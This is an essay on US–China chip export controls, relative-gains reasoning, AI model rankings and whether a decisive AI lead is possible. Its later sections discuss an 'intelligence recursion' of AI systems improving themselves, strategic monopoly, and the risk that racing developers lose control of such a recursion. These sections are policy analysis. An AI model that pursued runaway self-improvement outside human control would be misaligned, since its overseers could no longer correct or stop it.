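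American rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but did not clearly bar them from renting the same chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China. Since 2024 American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, was involved in smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

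A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. About 570 chips at the top of the range covered by the January rule would reach that limit, so the new rule also covers sites much too small to pre-train a frontier model.

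Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt, and no limit applies to them if the exporter reports them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

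The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of this business. A data centre owner in Malaysia who relied on the old advice, like power station owners in Pennsylvania, cannot tell what the authorities will decide next.

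### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. In July members put three bills into the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. The journalist Maggie Eastland describes their final form:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and give Congress a larger role in export decisions.
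- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips abroad, by location or by inventory checks.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American officials would first negotiate with those governments and then impose controls on the companies directly.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to go into the final defence package. The bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Trump has supported keeping Blackwell chips out of China but as of November had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 4 December he told reporters that at some point the country would have to get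 back to making chips. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* predicts that if the bills fail, they will return next year, when Democrats will control Congress.

Nvidia has begun to make concessions on chip tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called the technology untested and possibly unworkable, but Nvidia now says that smaller cloud providers outside the United States must use its software, which can show auditors where their chips are.

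### Whether American buyers go short

Some supporters of controls argue that each chip sold to China is one that an American company cannot buy. This was the basis of the Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Jim Banks that would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

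American and Chinese buyers want much the same thing. Most American developers would rather have newer chips than the H200, but Anthropic rents about 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1. Chips for either country need the same scarce high-bandwidth memory, so over the next year a chip for Alibaba will probably leave less memory for American buyers' chips.

The 879,868 licensed chips are about 2.7 times the 325,000 that Anthropic was renting from SpaceX in June, but Chinese companies received so few of them that licensed sales cannot explain much of the American shortage in 2026. The chips that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia may have contributed more to it, since American developers could have rented them instead. If the November rule ends these rentals, some of that capacity may go to American companies without any chip leaving Malaysia.

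The January rule already gives American customers priority, but the protection has gaps. An exporter must show that a sale to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". If every buyer normally waits a year, a year's wait does not count as a delay. The exporter must also certify that the chips will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The rule has no such condition for memory, so a chip maker that buys memory for Chinese orders could delay a competitor's American orders without delaying its own.

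A shortage is a reason to give American buyers priority, but not to ban exports. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, American companies order 80 and Chinese companies order 40. If the Americans have priority, they get 80 and the Chinese get 20. Under a ban, the Americans still get 80, and Nvidia has 20 chips that it cannot sell to China. If American companies order 120 instead, they get all 100 under either policy. That helps explain why Nvidia opposed the Gain AI Act in 2025, since its priority rule would have worked like a ban for as long as the shortage lasted.

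By the same reasoning, controls cost Nvidia less while American demand exceeds what it can make, because it can sell the chips Tencent would have bought to American cloud companies instead. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Once supply catches up with demand, American buyers will no longer be short of chips, and controls will become expensive for Nvidia because it will have chips that nobody outside China wants.

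### Whether China's gain is America's loss

Many supporters of the bills would object to the sales even if every American order arrived on time. Senator Pete Ricketts, who sponsored the Match Act, says the United States has the lead and can keep it only by acting now. The two countries cannot both be ahead, so he counts a chip that helps China catch up as a loss for the United States, however much Nvidia earns from it.

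Grieco's formula for relative gains gives the value of a deal to a state as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip sale is worth 10 to the United States in profit and 30 to China in extra computing. The sale's value to the United States is then 10 − 20k.

As Lieshout pointed out, the government should compare the result of the sale with what happens if it refuses. China would still gain something by using its own chips, and it might retaliate. The table compares the sale with three possible results of refusing it.

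| If the United States refuses | American gain | Chinese gain | The sale is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has poor substitutes | 0 | 5 | k is below about 0.67 |
| China has good substitutes | 0 | 20 | k has any value |
| China has poor substitutes and retaliates | −5 | 5 | k is below 1.5 |

Even someone who cares a great deal about the gap should allow the sale if China can buy a chip nearly as good at home, but if the Chinese chip is poor, moderate concern is enough to justify refusing. Much of the dispute between Nvidia and Congress is therefore about how good China's substitutes are.

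The January rule includes a relative-gains condition that limits China's purchases of a chip to half of American purchases. BIS says the rule's conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Because the limit applies to each chip separately, and American companies also buy Nvidia's Blackwells and newer Vera Rubins, the overall American lead would be much larger than two to one.

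The 25% fee narrows the gap only if Nvidia charges Chinese buyers more. If Nvidia pays the fee out of its ordinary price, the money moves from one American owner to another, and neither country's total changes.

The size of k should depend on what the chips are for, since a faster weapons laboratory might threaten the United States and a faster recommendation system in Shanghai hardly would. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and that no government would let its armed forces process sensitive data on rented foreign computers. The point about rented computers is persuasive and weakens the military case for the November rule. But Reuters reported that a Chinese university on an American blacklist, with close ties to the army, bought H200s in October 2026.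 This suggests that chips sold inside China are harder to keep from the military than the essay implies.

The Trump administration has behaved as if k were moderate. It permitted exports of the H200 but not the Blackwell, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that sales of older chips needed no further restriction. Congress seems to think k is higher.

### Whether controls build up Chinese rivals

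Nvidia says that a complete ban would speed up the development of Chinese chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump and several senators in December 2025 that limits on Nvidia would benefit only Chinese firms such as Huawei. Huang has a large financial interest in this argument, but it is still reasonable, because a company that loses its foreign supplier has to buy at home, and its money then pays for better domestic chips.

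Investors seem to agree. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion) when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose about 500% that day. Shares in Cambricon, another designer, had risen 144% in a year. But share prices reflect expected earnings, and a chip maker can earn a lot from customers who have no better choice.

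Chinese companies' orders suggest that domestic substitutes for American chips were still poor in 2026. Buyers with a good domestic alternative would have had little reason to seek more than 3.4 million American chips under strict conditions, or to rent others in Malaysia. On this evidence, the first row of the table describes the present better than the second. But the Cairo Review essay rightly notes that DeepSeek built strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls. Better algorithms can partly make up for missing chips, so withholding chips delays a rival by less than the number of chips would suggest.

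The future may look more like the second row. If refusing sales makes Huawei's chips good in five years instead of ten, controls help the United States for several years and then begin to hurt it. Whether they help overall depends on how much weight one gives the near future, and people who expect one state to win AI outright soon will give it nearly all the weight.

China's import policy weakens Nvidia's case. In December 2025, Nvidia and AMD were seeking import licences from Beijing as well as export licences from Washington, which may be one reason so few of the approved chips were shipped. If the Chinese government restricts chip imports to keep customers for its own manufacturers, Huawei will get those customers whether or not the United States allows Nvidia to sell. Allowing exports would slow Huawei only to the extent that Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips.

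The Match Act is partly a response to Nvidia's argument. Its supporters say that with less foreign equipment, China would find it harder to make chips that compete with Nvidia's, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In the terms of the table, the act would keep China's substitutes poor. Part of the cost would fall on allies, because the Netherlands and Japan would lose sales to protect an American lead and have no vote on the act. The Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, although it could probably sell some of the machines to TSMC and other companies that are building factories.

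### How China can retaliate

China also has materials that the United States needs, and by May 2025 it had answered American controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The restricted materials included gallium and germanium, which chip makers use. Like chips, these materials are easy to divide. Each government has withheld what it controls to make the other give way, which Hobbes would call repelling a competitor.

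Washington and Beijing agreed a truce in October 2025. China suspended its rare-earth restrictions for a year and promised to buy more American soybeans. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). China has also extended its pause on controls over gallium, germanium and antimony, but only to 27 January, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

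Both sides have kept adding restrictions during the truce. After the November rule on remote access, China's Commerce Ministry said the United States had departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Washington then proposed 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and said it might double them. At the end of November China imposed export controls on some advanced robots, and hours later American agencies warned companies that China had "weaponised its control of rare earth supplies", according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk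 warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

Each government says its own measures protect national security and the other's are aggressive. No court can decide whether the November rule broke the understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping, so each side judges for itself and reserves the right to respond. Distrust, in Hobbes's sense, explains these restrictions better than the desire for gain does, because the American government gives up tax revenue when it blocks a sale and the Chinese government gives up export earnings when it blocks a shipment of gallium.

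The threat of retaliation may also help to keep the peace. In the table, the prospect of losing minerals more than doubles the level of concern at which the United States should refuse a sale, from about 0.67 to 1.5. The countries in Skaperdas's model likewise divide a resource peacefully because each has enough arms to deter the other from fighting. But the threat also gives each side a reason to tighten its hold on whatever the other needs, and to spend heavily on doing without the other's goods. Building a second supply of rare earths outside China and a second chip industry inside it would cost both countries a great deal, and much of that spending would be unnecessary if they traded.

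Neither country needs the other's goods the way Hobbes's people need food. China has kept producing AI models with fewer chips, and the United States has survived the mineral bans, though Ricketts calls Communist China "the greatest existential threat to America". Both also have reasons to avoid a complete break. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group expects Xi to keep relations steady until the Communist Party's congress in October 2027, and Trump has repeatedly put the economy first.

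But peace in Hobbes's sense requires assurance, and a truce that the two governments renew for two months at a time gives companies very little. A Chinese developer planning a data centre for 2028 cannot count on American chips, and an American chip maker cannot count on Chinese gallium. Both have reason to buy early and store more than they need, which leaves less for everyone else even if neither government cuts off the other.

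## Judging the prize: is leadership in AI zero-sum?

Companies and governments can share chips, electricity and minerals, or produce more of them. They may still fight if their real aim is to be ahead, because only one party can be ahead however much they all have. Whether that makes the contest zero-sum depends on what the lead gives its holder. A developer might want it for the revenue, or hope to turn it into a lasting monopoly. A government might want a military or political lead that nobody can reverse, or fear that a rival will gain one.

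### Power as an advantage over someone else

In *The Elements of Law*, written in 1640, Hobbes reasoned that one person's power hinders another's. He concluded that power is no more than "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and that equal powers that oppose each other cancel out.

Suppose two developers' models score 60 and 40 on some test. If both scores rise by 30, both companies' customers get a much better model, but the first developer's lead is still 20 points. Anyone who cares only about the lead is in a zero-sum contest, like a state that cares only about relative gains.

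Hobbes also compares life to a race whose only goal is "being foremost". In this race, continually being overtaken is misery, continually overtaking the next runner is happiness, and leaving the course is death. He admits the comparison does not hold in every respect, and he uses it mainly to explain passions such as emulation and envy.

Field (2014) argues that Hobbes changed his concept of political power between his early and later works. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a person's power as his present means of getting some future good, and two people can both gain more of those means at the same time.

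In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", often because people cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. An AI developer with plenty of customers is in much the same position, because it will lose them if it stops improving its models while its competitors continue.

In the same chapter, Hobbes admires one kind of contest for first place. People who repay each other's favours may compete over who can do the other more good, which he calls "the most noble and profitable contention possible". One of them wins, but both have received favours. So wanting to be first need not make people enemies, and whether it does depends largely on what the loser loses.

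### Revenue from customers

Hobbes thought that a person's worth was his price, set by the buyer. In a passage from chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, reprinted in *Module 5*, a teaching text on power, he observes that a good military commander is worth a great deal in wartime and less in peace. A lead in AI is likewise worth only what customers will pay for it, and many will not pay much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model. Customers with such tasks can buy a cheaper model from someone else.

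Prices for the best models are also falling. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The previous version cost $10 and $50. OpenAI made an identical cut in the same month with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two companies' best models now have the same list price.

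The cost of getting a given job done has fallen faster than the price per token. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. If a company was willing to pay $100,000 a month for the older model's work, it can now get slightly better work for less than about $33,000, leaving it about $67,000 or more a month better off than if it had paid the full $100,000.

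That example relies on OpenAI's own figures, and a company's savings will depend on what it uses the model for. Part of the saving may also be a transfer from OpenAI, if it accepted a lower profit to win customers. But on another of OpenAI's tests, the new model scored higher while using 22% fewer output tokens. Work that takes fewer tokens generally takes less chip time, so some of the customer's saving does not come at anyone else's expense.

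Total revenue does not look fixed either. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in a few months of 2026. If all the new customers had come from other developers, those developers would have had compute to spare, and few apart from xAI seem to have had any. But each contract still goes to one bidder, and a developer that loses enough of them can fail.

The contest for revenue is therefore positive-sum if customers' gains are included. It may not be positive-sum among the developers alone, because they could spend so much keeping up with each other that most of the gain goes to their customers and to the companies that make their chips and memory.

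### A lasting monopoly

A monopolist could stop cutting prices and keep most of the gain, but only with a lead that its rivals could not close. No lead in the public rankings of late 2026 looks that secure.

First place changes often. In November Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had "changed hands again". But the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 was ahead only at its highest and most expensive level of effort, and that the leading models tied at 62 at the next level down.

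OpenAI also took the lead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164. OpenAI was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in software, so by November which company led depended on the measure.

| Measure, November 2026 | Leading model |
|---|---|
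| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) in the top two places |
| GDPx, with tasks from 11 fields such as chip design and law | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Arena, users' preferences in general use | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| Arena, users' preferences in web development | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Arena shows people answers from two anonymous models and asks which they prefer. In the general ranking that 钟 reported on 30 November, only 26 points separated the first model from the tenth. On the usual scale for such ratings, users would prefer the first model's answer to the tenth's about 54 times in 100, and to that of the highest-placed Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 56 times in 100. The first-placed model, Gemini 4 Carbon, cost a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2.

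Users' preferences probably understate the differences between models, because most questions are too easy to separate good ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave those two models and four others some of its own staff's tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, which leaves plenty of room for one developer to overtake another.

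Would-be monopolists also face open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough chips can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model being released with that score. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind at release. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 against 368 for Fable 5.2, and a closed model had first reached 337 only 93 days earlier.

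Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to estimate the gap at roughly four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, since developers can train their models on public questions. But even ten months is short compared with the 20 years a patent usually lasts.

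The gap between open-weight and closed models was once much wider. SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four tests, setting the best result of each period at 100. Llama 2, the leading open-weight model of 2023, scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. By December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5.

A developer whose model has a new ability can therefore expect to charge extra for it for some months, until someone else offers it more cheaply or gives it away. This makes a lasting monopoly unlikely as long as followers can keep learning from leaders. But the competition is no gentler, because a developer has to keep winning back its lead and, like a runner in Hobbes's race, soon falls behind if it stops to enjoy it.

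The followers may not always keep up. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, compares the pattern to a rubber band and expects its future to depend on whether leading companies can stop others from replicating their models cheaply. If Anthropic's defences against distillation work as well as it says, open-weight models should fall further behind. Moonshot or Amazon might also stop publishing weights once their models are good enough to sell at a high price. Even then, three American companies would still compete closely for first place, so the likelier danger is that a few companies share the market and stop undercutting each other.

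### The argument for a decisive lead

Governments worry about a different kind of lead. The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI. It starts from a premise much like Hobbes's, that states have no authority above them and cannot count on help. Each therefore tries to preserve its strength relative to the others for safety, even if it has no wish to dominate.

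Suppose a developer builds an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and then runs 10,000 copies. Those copies design a better system, which designs a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion". Even if it made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

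A state that alone had superintelligence could use it to invent weapons. Some might let it overpower other countries without undermining nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power and water systems. Others might undermine deterrence itself, by revealing the location of every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missiles an enemy fired back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this outcome a "strategic monopoly", because rivals would be at the winner's mercy, and suggests that the winner's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

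Unlike a lead on Arena, this would be impossible for two parties to share, divide or take turns holding. As in Skaperdas's example of a war that eliminates the loser, rivals who expect to lose for good have a strong reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends against trying to win the race to superintelligence. It argues that a government project to build one would be visible from satellites, and that China would sabotage it before accepting permanent defeat. It proposes that each state instead deter the others by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, as nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate.

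### How fast and how secret progress would have to be

A short lead becomes decisive only if the leader speeds up and the followers fail to do the same. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival's stays the same. A year later the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from three months to fifteen. If the rival doubles its pace too, it can cover the original gap in six weeks.

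There is now some evidence of acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that help from AI explained most of the speed-up. It saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

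The estimate is fragile. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Human researchers also remain in charge of the work, so this is well short of an intelligence recursion. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so if OpenAI and Google have sped up as much, none of the three is pulling ahead.

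A decisive lead also requires secrecy, because a rival that learns how the leader did it can do the same. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are believable, but withholding the evidence leaves outsiders, including other governments, to guess how far ahead the company is.

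The close scores on Arena and other public rankings are good evidence about the market for AI, but much weaker evidence about what a company or a government could do with a model it keeps to itself. METR described three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. As thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed.

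Secrecy also works against deterrence. A threat to sabotage a rival's dangerous project is useful only if the side making the threat can detect the project. A large data centre is easy to see from above, but an observer can't see whether the chips inside are running a better research method.

### Two replies

AI may turn out to resemble electricity more than the atomic bomb. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander suggests that Thomas Edison perhaps won the race for electricity, but that this only made him rich and did not change the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has electricity. On this view, most of the gains come from using a technology widely, so a country that gets it slightly later loses little.

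Späth agrees about most of the world. Countries such as Austria can use good AI without building frontier models, and their main task is to manage their dependence on the countries that do. But he thinks the United States and China are in a race that only one can win. He also describes military uses of AI, which came much sooner than those of electricity. At the start of the American attack on Iran in February 2026, a Pentagon system that used Anthropic's Claude helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

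That is a large advantage in war, and the United States got it from a commercial model, which suggests that a commercial lead can become a military one quite directly. But the advantage was over a country without nuclear weapons. It does not show that AI could protect the United States from a retaliatory Chinese missile, and a strategic monopoly would require that protection.

Alexander asks what follows if AI is only as important as electricity or cars. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research can accept his whole argument and still expect a race, because electricity, unlike such an AI, could not design its own improvements. The comparison with electricity therefore persuades only people who already doubt that progress will become very fast.

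In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Grace Werner (2024) calls talk of a single winner a "self-fulfilling prophecy". American companies tell their government that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, partly to win support and avoid unwanted regulation. Chinese leaders hear this too. If they believe it, they must either race to catch up or stop the leader, perhaps by attacking the supply of chips from Taiwan. Either response then confirms the companies' warnings.

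Werner wrote in August 2024 that China was about a year behind on public benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind in December 2026. This fits Werner's prediction that China would speed up, although Moonshot and Alibaba would have wanted better models to sell anyway. Werner also believes that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but she argues that frightening the rival is a bad way to keep that advantage. She proposes giving other countries access to frontier models on secure hardware.

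### How likely a decisive lead has to be

Neither reply shows that a decisive lead is impossible, and a small chance of permanent defeat may be enough to justify fear. Hobbes writes in chapter 11 that fear of oppression inclines people "to anticipate, or to seek aid by society", meaning to strike first or join others for protection. A government that fears a rival's lead has a similar choice between racing and making an agreement.

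Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement to slow down and share the benefits is worth 10 units to a government for certain. But its rival might cheat, so if a decisive lead is possible, signing raises the rival's chance of getting it from 50% to 60%. The government thinks a permanent lead for its rival would be 1,000 units worse than a permanent lead of its own. If p is the probability that a decisive lead is possible at all, the government's expected loss from this risk is p × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100p units.

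| Probability of a decisive lead (p) | Certain gain from signing | Average loss from the rival's cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | Sign |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 30% | 10 | 30 | Race |

Two officials who disagree only about p can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. If a rival's permanent lead were 10,000 worse instead of 1,000, the government should race whenever p was above 1%. Different estimates of p also help explain the disagreement over chip sales, because someone who thinks a decisive lead is likely will mind every Chinese gain much more than someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology.

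This reasoning can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. It also leaves out the dangers of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who started an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. Suppose that racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which the government also loses 1,000, again only if AI becomes powerful enough for a decisive lead. The average loss from this added risk is 50p, so signing is better as long as 10 + 50p is more than 100p, which means a p below 20%. If racing adds 10 points or more, signing is better for any p. Anyone who thinks AI could conquer the world for its owner should also worry that the owner might not be able to control it.

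Racing is also less useful when both governments do it, because the rival's chance goes back to 50%. Neither gains an advantage, and both give up the 10 and accept the extra risk of disaster, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Hobbes's solution would be a common power, but inspections would be a smaller change that would also help. If inspectors could catch most cheating, so that signing raised the rival's chance by only 2 points, the average loss would fall to 20p and the government should sign whenever p was below 50%.

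AI companies are trying something like this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for all frontier developers to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. According to McCandlish, Anthropic's commitment includes outside evaluators working inside the company. Two months after Amodei's call, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This shows why a rival would want to check for itself, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since most of the period METR studied came before the call. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a treaty between governments without verification would be "toothless".
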